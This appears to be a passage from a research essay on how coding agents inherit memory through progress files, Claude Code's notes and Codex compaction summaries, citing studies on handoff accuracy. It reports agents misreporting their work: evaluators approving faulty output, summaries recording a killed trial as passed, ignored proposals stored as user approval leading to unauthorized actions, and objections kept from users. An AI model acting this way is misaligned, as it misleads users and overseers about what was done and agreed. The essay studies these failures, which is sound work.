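Anthropic kept technical detail out of the planner's specification so that an early mistake would not spread through the later work, a problem the long feature lists had also caused. The agents communicate through files. In the first version, the generator wrote a file proposing what it would build next and how to verify it, and the evaluator replied in that file or a new one until they agreed. The procedure therefore identifies the criticism in a file as coming from an agent with a different job. Authorship is less clear in a shared progress file, where every session has the same role and leaves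 the same kind of note.

Anthropic introduced the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separating the evaluator from the agent was not enough, because early evaluators found real faults, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. Anthropic needed several rounds of prompt changes to make them stricter. The eventual improvement came from combining a separate context, a demanding prompt and browser tests, so it doesn't measure how a model treats work it believes is its own.

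With Opus 4.6, Anthropic simplified the harness again. It stopped dividing the build into short stages and had the evaluator test the application at the end, but it kept the files. Prabaker and Wilson warned that compaction summaries lose detail and can drift, so continuous sessions still need a written record. They recommended a project description that the agents keep up to date and a timestamped log of what the agent tried, what fault the evaluator found, which fix the agent applied and whether it worked. Such a log records failed attempts as well as the current state. The shop's agent could learn from it that an earlier session had tried changing the API first and that every request had failed, which would explain the plan.

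### Claude Code's notes to itself

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, can also save notes without a special initializer. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes Claude Code's automatic memory file, `MEMORY.md`, as "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions". The notes cover build commands Claude has learned, patterns it has noticed and mistakes to avoid.

This wording presents the notes as the work of one continuing author much more directly than the coding template does. But it is written for people who use Claude Code, and a harness can describe a file one way to its users and another way to the model. The description alone doesn't establish that Claude reads the notes as its own.

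At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever comes first. A warning on line 230 does not load automatically, so a note's position can matter more than its wording. Claude receives the notes without deciding to open the file and before it has looked at the code, and it may act on a remembered build command without having been told to test it first. In Anthropic's application-building harness, by contrast, the agent reads its notes as the first step of an inspection.

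Claude Code keeps these notes in `MEMORY.md`, apart from the project conventions and user preferences in `CLAUDE.md`. This roughly separates what Claude has learned from what people have told it to do, but the two get mixed if Claude saves a user's preference as something it noticed, or if a person edits `MEMORY.md`.

The documentation also implies a limit on what counts as "itself". When Claude hands a research task to a subagent, the subagent gets its own copy of `CLAUDE.md` but not the main session's automatic memory, though a developer can give a custom subagent its own memory file. In this sense, "itself" includes a later main session, possibly weeks afterwards, but not a subagent working for Claude at that moment, even if both run on the same model.

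Anthropic has since added a process called dreaming to a related product, Claude Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and curates what the agent will remember. As with Letta's feature of the same name, a process other than the session that did the work can now change the record of it.

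### A migration resumed from a note

None of these accounts measures how well an agent resumes from a note it wrote. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), who work at Corvic AI, ran a small test in *The Agent Board*. The board, which Corvic makes, is a shared task table that agents use to coordinate. An agent that has to wait for a long job writes a note in its task and ends its turn. When the job finishes, the harness starts a new turn, and the agent can continue from the note.

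Unlike a progress file, each task on the board lists every agent that has posted to it. But each post replaces the whole task, so the list doesn't show who wrote a particular sentence. A record can also be wrong even when its author is listed. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 real delegations, in which three workers failed. The board showed all three tasks as done because the system marked a task as done whenever the worker stopped. In one case the worker had left its output files but no report, and the agent that requested the work evidently continued from the files.

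The test was a simulation with one small commercial model. An agent migrated 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time and discovered partway through that it had to keep using a certain batch-size flag, which sets how much data to process at once. It then started a job lasting hours and had to end its turn. When it resumed, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables migrated, the next table in the plan and the flag. A run succeeded only if all four were exactly right.

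Hunt and colleagues compared five things from which the agent could resume, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Resumed from | Successes, 10 tables | Successes, 50 tables | Successes, 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note, content left to the agent | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note, with a list of the four facts to include | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Vague note ("waiting for the migration job to finish") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
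| Empty record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the writing agent was told only to leave a note for a reader with no access to the conversation. Successes fell from 20 to 1 at 200 tables, but 17 of the 19 failures lacked only the number of tables migrated. In those runs, the resumed agent got the identifier, the next table and the flag right, but left the number blank because the writing agent had not put it in its note. One other run gave a wrong number, and the last produced an answer that the scoring program couldn't read.

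Hunt and colleagues point out that the number of finished tables was easy to reconstruct from the full history and impossible to recover once the history was gone. The note-writer may also have left it out because an agent can continue the migration without it, even though the test later required it. To continue, an agent needs the identifier to find its job, the flag to run the next step and the name of the next table. At least 18 of the 20 runs, counting the one success, had these three facts. In a real migration, the agent could also have counted the finished tables in the database.

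The list of required facts solved the problem completely in this test, but it also told the note's writer which facts would be tested. The result shows that a short note can carry four known facts. At 200 tables, the resuming prompt took about 640 tokens with the note, compared with 8,308 with the full history. Longer and less predictable work may depend on facts that nobody thought to list. Including the tokens spent writing the note, a single resumption took 10,978 tokens, against 9,401 for rereading the history. An agent that resumed several times from the same note would probably save tokens.

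This experiment did not test the effect of authorship, because the same model wrote and read every note and no group received the same note labelled as another agent's. The questions measured whether facts were preserved in the handoff. The agent never had to choose between following the note's plan and departing from it, so the experiment did not measure uptake either.

A researcher could test both by giving agents the complete notes from the third row under different authorship labels and letting each agent continue the migration. If the notes gave the wrong name for the next table, the test would also show whether either label made the agents more likely to check the database before acting.

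## Compaction summaries in Claude Code and Codex

Unlike a progress file, which an agent can correct as it works, a compaction summary usually comes from a single request that the harness makes when the context window is nearly full. The harness then removes the conversation that the summary describes. Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both continue from such summaries. Claude Code presents the summary as part of an ongoing session, while one version of compaction in Codex attributes it to another language model.

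### Compaction as a procedure

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats compaction as an algorithm that an agent runs on its state, which consists of the user's queries, the model's responses and the results of tool calls. Agents have a reason to run it even before the context window is full, because models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, a problem known as context rot.

The paper analyses a single compaction as a game. In one version, the algorithm reads a history *h* and writes a message *m* of limited length, and the answer to a query *q* then has to come from *m*:

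$$m = C(h), \qquad |m| \le b, \qquad a = A(q, m).$$

Here *C* is the compaction algorithm, *b* is the length limit and *A* is whatever produces the answer. The paper connects such games to communication complexity, the study of how much information one party must send another for the other to compute a result. The analysis therefore treats the writer and the reader of the summary as separate parties, even if they are the same model.

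An authorship label has no role in this game because a message contains the same facts whoever wrote it. If the summary leaves out that the online shop's database lacks an address column, a label can't restore that fact. But a label might affect whether the agent keeps to the summary's plan to migrate the database first, because a language model reads the label along with everything else.

### One compaction in Claude Code

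Suppose the shop's agent has found the missing column, decided to migrate the database first and written half of the migration script when its context window is nearly full. Claude Code then compacts the conversation automatically. The user can also compact it earlier with `/compact`. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* presents this as an option alongside continuing, rewinding and clearing the session.

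According to Anthropic, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary and reloads most of what it loaded at startup. It also re-reads up to five files. The resumed agent may therefore receive both the current text of the migration script and the summary's description of it, and can notice if they differ.

Claude Code introduces the summary with a short message. According to *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an independent description, the message begins "This session is being continued from a previous conversation that ran out of context." The next sentence says that the summary covers the earlier part of the conversation.

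Anthropic has published almost the same opening in example code for developers. In *Session memory compaction*, Shamon (2026) puts this opening in a user message, followed by the summary, which he calls "the session memory", and ends with "Continue from where we left off." His example is the closest official guide, but it is a chat application, so it doesn't prove that Claude Code also uses the user role.

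The message doesn't name an author. The agent can infer that it took part in the earlier conversation, because the session is the same, and it may also assume that it wrote the summary. That assumption would be correct in Shamon's code, where the Claude model that held the conversation also writes the summary, under the same system message, in response to a final user message asking for it.

### One compaction in Codex

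Codex is open source, so anyone can read its instructions for compaction. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Codex compression/compaction*, went through the code in March 2026 and found two routes. Codex takes the local route when it runs on a model from a provider other than OpenAI:

1. Codex compares the size of the conversation with a limit, by default 90 per cent of the context window. For a window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is 180,000. Users can lower it but not raise it.
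2. Codex adds a user message that asks for "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should cover progress, key decisions, constraints, the user's preferences, next steps and any critical data.
3. The model that has been doing the work replies, and Codex takes the reply as the summary.
4. Codex adds a fixed prefix, which begins "Another language model started to solve this problem".
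5. Codex builds a new history from the most recent user messages, up to a total of 20,000 tokens, followed by the summary in a user message of its own.
6. The new history replaces the old one.

*OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of Codex's source code, quotes the same handoff prompt. It adds that automatic compaction can happen mid-turn, and the agent then continues with the user's request. Manual compaction ends the turn, and the user can add instructions for the summary.

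On this route, the label is usually false if "another language model" means a different network, because the same model writes and reads the summary. The new history contains none of that model's earlier replies, so nothing in it contradicts the label. The label is accurate in one case that sam-saffron-jarvis describes. When a user switches to a model with a smaller context window and the conversation is too long for it, Codex has the previous model write the summary before the new one takes over.

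When Codex compacts a thread a second time, the model writing the new summary has the first one in its history, under the "another language model" prefix, and has to prepare a handoff for yet another model. The same model could write three summaries in a row and read each previous one as someone else's. After a manual compaction, Codex warns users that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

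The position of the summary also matters. Letta places its summary before the user messages it keeps, whereas Codex places it after them. If a model gives priority to the later of two user messages, as OpenAI's published rules require, a garbled instruction in Codex's summary could override the user's real one. OpenAI wrote those rules for its own models, and the local route is used mainly with other companies' models, but these may behave similarly. The prefix attributes the summary to a model, so the resumed agent has less reason to take "migrate the database first" for an order from the user.

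### Compaction with OpenAI's own models

Codex normally runs on OpenAI's models, and for these it sends the conversation to an OpenAI service made for compaction. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the service returns a shorter list of items that replaces the old conversation. One of them is encrypted and "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". OpenAI describes this item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable", and adds that the new context can also include items kept from the old one.

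According to sam-saffron-jarvis, Codex keeps the encrypted item, the real user messages, and any assistant messages that the service returns. A resumed OpenAI model may therefore see some of its earlier replies in the assistant role, unlike a model on the local route.

Outsiders can't read the encrypted item, so they can't tell whether it contains an authorship label, either the same prefix or different wording. The public code shows that Codex agents on the local route receive the sentence about another language model, but it doesn't show that every Codex agent does.

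### How Codex came to mention another model

The repository's history shows three ways of asking for a summary within four months. In July 2025, *SUMMARY.md* (aibrahim-oai, 2025) described the model as a "summarization assistant" that reads a conversation between a user and "a coding-focused AI (Codex)". A summary written under this prompt would naturally describe Codex in the third person.

In September, the commit *feat: context compaction* made Codex request a summary by adding a user turn to the conversation, so the model wrote the summary within its own conversation. Codex then combined all the earlier user messages and the summary into a "bridge", the commit's term, and started again from the bridge alone.

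In November, aibrahim-oai (2025) added the wording about another model as part of a set of changes. The changes listed in the description are a prefix for the summary, a new compaction prompt, support for several compactions in one task and a filter that removes old summaries. According to the description, having several user messages also confuses the model. The description doesn't explain why the summary is attributed to another language model, and nobody asks about it in the discussion below.

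Codex uses the prefix to tell summaries from real requests, since both are user messages. It checks whether a message begins with the prefix. Without this check, an old summary could pass into the next history as something the user had written. But any fixed sentence would work for this purpose, including "Here is your summary of your earlier work", so the check doesn't explain why the prefix mentions another model.

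OpenAI's engineers may have wanted wording that would stay true if the user changed models. They may also have found that models write fuller notes for another model than for themselves, or they may have thought of each model call as a separate model. All three explanations are guesses.

### What the two wordings imply

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison of how agents treat the same summary under the two labels. Experiments have compared "your" with "another AI" as labels for answers placed in a model's context, but those answers are short, while a compaction summary can cover hours of work. Any claim about the labels' likely effects on a resumed coding agent is therefore an inference from their wording.

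In Claude Code's version, the plan to migrate first is a decision made earlier in a session that is still running. An agent that changed the API first would be departing from its own plan and would presumably need a reason. Codex's prefix describes a problem that another model "started to solve" and instructs the new model to use the summary "to assist with your own analysis", which leaves more room to reconsider the order of work. This helps if the plan was a mistake, but the new model could also abandon a plan the user had approved. Codex reduces that risk by keeping recent user messages word for word, since the approval may be among them.

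The labels could also affect how much the agent trusts a factual claim. A model that treats the summary as its own may assume that it saw the evidence for "all tests pass" and has only lost the details. Codex's prefix makes it clear that the reader did not do the earlier work. This accurately describes the resumed call's position even when the same model wrote the summary, because the call can no longer see the test output. But the prefix may not make the agent more sceptical, since the agent could consider the other model competent and accept everything in the summary.

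Two parts of Codex's prefix could affect whether the model checks the summary. The first is a statement that the model has access to the state of the tools the earlier model used, so it can look at the files and run the tests. The second is an instruction to "avoid duplicating work", which could discourage the model from running the tests again, since that duplicates work if the summary is right. Claude Code's opening contains no comparable advice, but its harness gives the agent some current files anyway. A difference in behavior between the two products could therefore come from how the summary is labeled or from what each harness restores.

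The wording may affect the writer as well as the reader. A model asked to brief "another LLM" might explain why the migration must come first, which it could leave out of a note to itself. But telling the writer about the reader isn't always enough. In the migration test by Hunt and colleagues, the writing agent knew its reader would have no access to the conversation, yet it usually omitted the number of finished tables.

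A user who inspects a summary may not see the label. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display them, would let an agent send its summary to the user's screen. Under the proposal, the displayed text should match the summary the agent keeps but exclude "internal prompt framing or instructions". The shop's owner could then approve a line such as "Migrate the database first" without knowing whether the agent reads it as its own decision or someone else's.

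### Anthropic's API and cookbook versions

Anthropic also offers compaction to developers who build their own harnesses. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API can summarize a conversation automatically once the input reaches a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default and must be at least 50,000. The default prompt is more explicit about authorship than Claude Code's message. It begins "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above" and asks for a summary "so you can continue to make progress" in a later context.

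The API returns the summary inside the model's response, in what Anthropic calls a compaction block. The developer adds this response to the conversation as an assistant message, and on the next request the API drops everything before the block. The developer sees no sentence introducing the summary, but its assistant role presents it as the model's own writing.

The prompt's "you have written" is slightly too broad, since a conversation also contains the user's messages and tool results. In the shop's session, the agent wrote only the plan, but the summary also has to cover the owner's wishes and the database's error messages.

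A developer can replace the entire default prompt with a custom one. Anthropic's sample replacement is an instruction to focus on preserving code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. It doesn't mention who wrote the transcript or who will read the summary. A developer who only wanted more code in the summaries would also delete the statement that the model is summarizing its own work, perhaps without noticing.

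Anthropic has since added a version in which the application decides when to compact, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends it wherever it is available. The application requests a summary and puts the returned block at the start of the messages, in place of the messages it summarizes. The application can keep recent turns word for word and have Claude write the summary while work continues. Developers can also write their own summarizer and send the summary back as a message of their own. The same paragraph about the shop could therefore arrive in Claude's block or in the developer's message.

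Shamon's cookbook (a collection of worked examples) follows this last pattern. His prompt refers to the model in the third person, asking for a summary that serves "the assistant's ability to continue working". The result then goes into a user message. Four published designs from the two companies therefore combine label and role in four ways:

| Design | Words addressed to the summary's writer | How the summary reaches the resumed agent |
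|---|---|---|
| Codex, other providers' models | "another LLM" will resume the task | User message beginning "Another language model" |
| Codex, OpenAI's models | Not visible | Encrypted item |
| Claude API, automatic compaction | "You have written a partial transcript" | Compaction block in an assistant message |
| Shamon's cookbook | "the assistant's ability to continue working" | User message beginning "This session is being continued" |

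*Codex CLI Context Management Research*, an independent comparison of five harnesses, lists Claude Code as using the API's automatic compaction. If that is right, some versions of Claude Code may deliver the summary in a compaction block instead of introducing it with the continuation message.

Shamon demonstrates his version with a writing assistant for a mystery story. After five exchanges, the conversation reached 13,343 tokens, and Claude reduced it to 3,227 in about 27 seconds. In the first chapter, the heroine records the level of a shrinking lake as 1,128.1 feet. The second chapter, written after compaction, begins with the lake 0.3 feet lower, at 1,127.8 feet. The exact figure evidently survived, and the model used it correctly. Shamon's prompt asks for specific values, which probably helped, but one story isn't enough to tell how often such details survive or whether the introduction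 had any effect.

The model doesn't necessarily adopt the voice that a prompt suggests. In *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), Claude processes five customer-service tickets and compacts whenever the input exceeds 5,000 tokens, a limit set low for the demonstration. The first summary is almost entirely impersonal ("Marked complete", "Next step"). Its only "I" is in a note that the help database has no category for shipping and that "I searched the nearest available category" instead. The second summary still mentions the missing category but omits the workaround, including the "I".

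In this example, the compaction block replaces the whole history, including the user's original request, so the resumed agent receives the seven-step procedure only as Claude's paraphrase. The paraphrase is accurate, but if it had left out a step, the agent would have had no original to compare it with. Codex would probably have kept a request this short word for word.

### OpenClaw's quoted summaries

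OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, can run Codex inside itself. When it starts a Codex conversation that needs earlier history, it supplies a starting text that quotes any summaries as prior context, separate from the current request. This label doesn't indicate who wrote the summaries. OpenClaw limits the amount of old history, but the limit doesn't apply to the current request or required instructions, so a long history can't displace them. If OpenClaw omits older history that no summary covers, it adds a notice of the omission.

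This arrangement addresses the risk that the agent will mistake an old plan for a new instruction. If the quoted summary contains "migrate the database first" and the current request is "just fix the API today", the agent can see which one is current without knowing who wrote the summary. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text also has no authority by default. The notice is useful because an agent that knows part of the record is missing can look for it or ask.

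Quoting the summary doesn't make it true or settle whether the agent should regard the earlier work as its own. The current request may also depend on the quoted history. If the user's latest message is just "continue", the agent has to take its plan from that history.

The quoting also applies only to what OpenClaw itself supplies. When a user requests compaction in such a conversation, OpenClaw passes the request to Codex, which uses whichever of its own compaction routes applies. An agent could therefore inherit its history first as quoted prior context and then, after a compaction, as an encrypted item or the work of another language model. OpenClaw has its own compaction for other sessions. According to OpenClaw, one trigger is the context exceeding the model's window minus a reserve.

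### When an unfinished check becomes a confirmed result

All these designs depend on the summary being accurate. The July 2026 paper *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes how agent tools such as Claude Code report confirmed results from processes that were killed. It extends earlier work on how unreliably language models evaluate themselves to what it calls operational self-reports, meaning a model's statements about what it has done. The compacted summary is central to the problem because it serves as the model's memory of the session.

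In the shop example, a summary might turn an unverified claim into a confirmed one. Suppose the agent starts a trial migration on a copy of the database and says it should pass. The operating system kills the process before it finishes, and compaction begins soon afterwards. The conversation contains the command and the agent's expectation, but no result. The summary lists "trial migration passed" among the completed work. The harness removes the conversation, and the resumed agent migrates the live database.

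Before compaction, the agent could have checked the earlier conversation and found that the trial returned no result. Afterwards, it has a definite statement that the trial passed and nothing that contradicts it. If it believes it wrote the summary, it may believe it saw the trial pass. If it thinks another model wrote the summary, it may be more likely to ask for evidence, or it may skip a second trial to avoid duplicating work.

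Summaries can also preserve a model's judgement of its own work after the work is no longer in the context. In Navid's example, the first summary records that the reply to one customer "made no unsupported claims". The second summary repeats this, although the reply has since been removed from the context. The judgement may well be correct, but the resumed agent could check it only by retrieving the reply from the ticket system.

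*Slipstream* (2026) gives three examples of failures after compaction, taken from real runs of browsing and coding agents. In one, an agent had partly verified a candidate named Tom and had not yet examined two others. After compaction, it moved on to one of the others, never finished verifying Tom and got the answer wrong. In a coding task, the agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. After compaction, it removed a function from both, and the tests failed. In the third run, the agent had identified an 18-inch performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent spent the rest of the run searching for the wrong man. The paper calls such failures silent because the damage appears only when the task goes wrong.

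These traces show that a resumed agent can follow a false summary for a long time, but not that it did so because it took the summary for its own work. An agent that lost the instruction to leave a file alone would have had no reason to avoid changing the file, whether the summary was presented as its own writing or someone else's.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) looks at the same problem across twelve models, using tasks that an agent had completed successfully without compaction. The four strongest models all failed on 15.2 per cent of the search tasks, 7.3 per cent of the coding tasks and 32.0 per cent of the workspace tasks. Within each type of task, the length of the conversation before compaction had almost no correlation with accuracy. According to the paper's case studies, accuracy depended more on how many essential details the history contained and whether the summary preserved their status.

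In one of these cases, all twelve compacted contexts kept the central fact but differed in its status, or how firmly the summary presented it as established. That difference separated the runs that succeeded quickly from those that ended in exhaustion. In another case, compaction gave the fact a status it had not had before. A test that only checks whether facts survive would miss both differences.

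As the point of compaction moved from 25 to 75 per cent, accuracy on coding tasks rose for all twelve models, while accuracy on search tasks fell for eleven of them. One possible explanation the paper examines is that the coding agents had already run their tests by the time of a later compaction. If so, a late summary of a coding task could contain a settled result, while a search agent may have more half-checked candidates to keep apart.

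Some of the published prompts make it easy to lose such distinctions. Shamon's prompt has the writer record which actions succeeded and which failed, with headings for completed work and for errors. The killed trial fits neither heading. It could go under "Active Work", which covers partial results, but only if the writer notices that the trial never finished. For pending tasks, the same prompt has the writer separate what the user explicitly requested from what the model assumed. A similar rule for completed work could separate results the agent saw from results it expected. The shop's summary would then read "trial migration started, process killed, no result seen", and the resumed agent would have reason to run the trial again whether it treated the line as its own writing or another model's.

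## How saved notes misstate who said what

A resumed agent can take the source of a statement into account only if its inherited memory records that source. A label such as Codex's "another language model" applies to the whole summary, but one line may come from the user, another from a test result and another from a guess by the agent. Whoever writes the summary has to record the source of each line, and agents often fail to do so.

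Suppose that three things happen while the online shop's agent works on delivery addresses. The owner writes, "I think you should change the API first." The agent offers to delete the backup of the database once the migration has finished, and the owner replies about something else. The owner also mentions that nobody uses the old version of the shop's app any more. The agent then saves this note:

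> My first idea was to change the API before the database. The user wants me to delete the backup after the migration. The old app has no users.

Each sentence has some basis in the conversation, but each misstates where it came from:

- "My first idea" presents the owner's advice as the agent's own thinking.
- "The user wants" presents the agent's proposal as an agreement.
- "The old app has no users" presents the owner's claim as a fact.

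### Advice restated as the agent's own idea

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents confident but wrong advice and analysed how they responded. The name refers to the XY problem, in which a person asks about an attempted solution (X) when their actual problem is something else (Y). For example, a driver might ask how to install a louder stereo because the engine is rattling.

XYEval turns an existing benchmark into a test of this problem by changing only the instruction. On most benchmarks, a language model sees the correct answer, works out a plausible wrong approach and writes it as a suggestion that begins "I think". Because the files and tests are unchanged, an agent that ignores the suggestion can still succeed. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Wu and colleagues also removed any diagnosis in the original bug report so that the agent would not receive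 two conflicting diagnoses.

They tested five models on six benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.5 solved 80.5 per cent of the tasks without the bad advice and 64.0 per cent with it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0 to 75.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash each lost 7 to 9 percentage points. The largest relative drop was 46.7 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks.

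Wu and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes described the user's suggestions as their own. In one task, the user blamed a web form for not cleaning up usernames. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". In another, the user pointed to a particular function, and the agent called the same diagnosis its "gut feeling".

To measure this, they used a language model as a judge, in two stages:

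1. The judge extracted every claim in which the agent indicated whose idea it was, and classified it as first person ("My proposed fix") or third person ("The user suggested").
2. The judge then decided whether each claim adopted or evaluated the misleading suggestion.

They ran the same analysis on the original tasks, where no user had made the suggestion. Some matches occur there too, because an agent can reach the same wrong idea unaided or the judge can make a mistake. With the misleading advice, the rate of first-person claims more than doubled in both models they audited.

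The increase doesn't prove that the agents lost track of who made the suggestion. Some increase would occur anyway, because an agent that has just read an idea has more reason to discuss it. "I think" can also express agreement with someone else's idea, and the agents may have copied the phrase from the suggestions, which all began with it. Phrases like "my initial thought" are better evidence of confusion because they are about where the idea came from.

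Wu and colleagues measured all this only within single runs, while the user's message was still in the context. A context reset could make the error harder to correct. If the shop's agent writes "my first idea" during a session, the owner's message is still there to contradict it. If the phrase goes into a summary and the harness removes the message, the resumed agent inherits a false account of its own reasoning.

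Another part of the analysis suggests that agents drop the source because they accept the advice as fact and so have little reason to mention who offered it. Wu and colleagues took the cases in which an agent followed the bad advice and sorted them by the reason the agent gave. Depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it in 53.5 to 89.3 per cent of these cases, and appealed to the user's authority in only 2.1 to 9.8 per cent.

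A general warning about misguided users barely helped on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative drop was 10.9 per cent without the warning and 11.1 per cent with it. An instruction that quoted the misleading suggestion and told the agent not to follow it eliminated the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still lost 7.9 per cent. That instruction contained much more information than a source label would, but the result suggests that marking a particular line as doubtful is more useful than putting a general caution at the top of a note.

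Agents may also leave their objections unstated. In simulated customer-service conversations, the three Gemini models usually noticed, in their private reasoning, the problem with the customer's suggestion. In 23 to 34 per cent of the conversations where they noticed it, they didn't tell the customer. A harness that summarized only the visible conversation could then record that the agent agreed with the user, even though it had objected in its reasoning.

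### A proposal recorded as an agreement

When an agent proposes something and the user doesn't answer, the agent needs to know in later sessions that the user never agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to track this "grounding awareness." In the paper's main example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and moves on without answering in the other. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

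The benchmark has 160 scenarios, each with five versions of the history. The user accepts the proposal, ignores it, revises it or limits it to certain situations, or else the assistant never makes it. Everything else stays the same, including the later event that tests the agent. Chen and colleagues follow the information through four stages:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{write}} M \xrightarrow{\text{retrieve}} \widetilde{M} \xrightarrow{\text{agent}} \hat{a}.$$

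*H* is the conversation history, *M* is what the memory system stores, *M* with a tilde is what it retrieves for the new request, and *â* is the agent's action. The main score, Sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the agent acts correctly both times:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i v_i.$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs. For each pair, *u* is 1 if the agent acts correctly after the user accepted the proposal, *v* is 1 if it acts correctly after the user ignored it, and each is 0 otherwise. An agent scores zero if it always carries out the proposal or always asks.

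Across four memory systems and four models, Sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. An agent that chose between acting and asking by coin toss would average 0.25, so the low scores suggest that these agents mostly treated accepted and ignored proposals alike. A second score, Contextual Selectivity, which measures whether the agent follows an accepted proposal only in the situations the user specified, ranged from 0.00 to 0.38. The models were small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and stronger models might do better.

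Poor recall doesn't explain these results. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the memory system MemOS scored 0.75 on an existing test of whether an agent keeps up with changed information, but its Sensitivity was 0.11. Giving the model the full history raised Sensitivity only to 0.14.

Chen and colleagues then traced the wrong actions back to the stage at which each system had lost the user's response:

| What the agent received | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Retrieved but not used | Other errors |
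|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

LangMem lost the distinction mostly when writing memories, and A-Mem mostly when searching them. With MemOS, the evidence often reached the agent, but the agent still acted wrongly. Better notes would prevent many of these errors, but the agent also has to use them.

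Agents given the full history carried out an action between 23 and 44 percentage points more often when the assistant had suggested it and the user had ignored the suggestion than when the assistant had never suggested it. This looks as if the agents were adopting their own plan without approval. But no group received the same proposal attributed to another agent, so the result doesn't show whether the agents followed it because it was theirs.

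Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems. Of the ignored proposals they kept in memory, the agents stored 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed information or facts about the user. The line "The user wants me to delete the backup" in the shop's note contains the same mistake. A resumed agent that respects its user's wishes would act on that line and delete the backup.

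When DeepSeek-Flash received only the assistant's proposals, its Sensitivity was 0.04. Adding a statement of whether the user had accepted each proposal raised the score to 0.43. With the model's reasoning switched on, the same addition raised it from 0.07 to 0.73. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score stayed near zero even with this information.

Chen and colleagues built a Grounding Layer for use outside the test, alongside an existing memory system. It keeps a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which part of the conversation supports it. Before a consequential action, it applies fixed rules to the ledger and can check the original conversation. Adding it to LangMem raised Qwen's Sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.51 and cut its rate of unauthorized actions from 0.44 to 0.08.

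Some of that gain comes from the checks rather than the ledger. Chen and colleagues compared the Grounding Layer with a version that applied the same rules to the original conversation but kept no ledger, and found that the ledger significantly helped DeepSeek but not Qwen. Both versions needed access to the original conversation, which an agent often lacks after compaction.

Approval is also harder to record in real conversations than in the benchmark. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users gave no response to 24.3 per cent of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3 per cent only implicitly. In a further test, agents responded to unanswered and implicitly accepted proposals in much the same way. If the shop's owner answers the plan with "how long will the migration take?", a note shouldn't record a clear yes or no.

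### A user's claim recorded as a fact

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user presents a doubtful claim over five turns and the agent can save it. The harness then deletes the conversation and starts a new chat in the same workspace, where the agent is given three neutral questions. The agent can carry the claim over only through notes it chose to write, so this test is closer to a real handoff than XYEval is.

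Sixteen models ran under OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, with 1,600 tasks for each combination. Each claim appeared in four framings: a personal opinion, a signed memory (a note the user wrote), a statement about the situation, and a procedure for future tasks.

How a claim was framed strongly affected whether the agents saved it. Under Hermes-Agent, they saved 74 per cent of the claims framed as signed memories, 57 per cent of those framed as procedures and 23 per cent of those framed as opinions. Under OpenClaw, they saved 77 per cent of the procedures and 7 per cent of the opinions. A user could therefore get the same doubtful claim saved much more easily by presenting it as a note than as an opinion.

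Mao and colleagues count a downstream failure when answers in the new chat still rely on the claim. Agents seldom saved opinions, yet the failure rates for opinions were 40 to 41 per cent, close to the 44 to 48 per cent for statements about the situation. Most of the failures with opinions must therefore have happened without a saved note. A follow-up question alone can lead a model to the same mistaken view, as happened in 35.6 per cent of the runs without a saved note.

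When the agent had saved the claim, the failure rate was 68.1 per cent. Some of the difference from runs without a saved claim may arise because models that readily accept a claim are also more likely to save it, but a gap of 28.4 percentage points remained when runs of the same task were compared. The newest models failed less often overall, but they still failed in 40.8 per cent of runs with a saved claim, compared with 16.8 per cent of runs without one.

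Agents often changed the user's claim when they saved it. In 38.8 per cent of the runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a background fact. In 25.0 per cent, they left out that the claim came from the user. Later answers agreed with the claim most often when the agent had given it more authority in the note.

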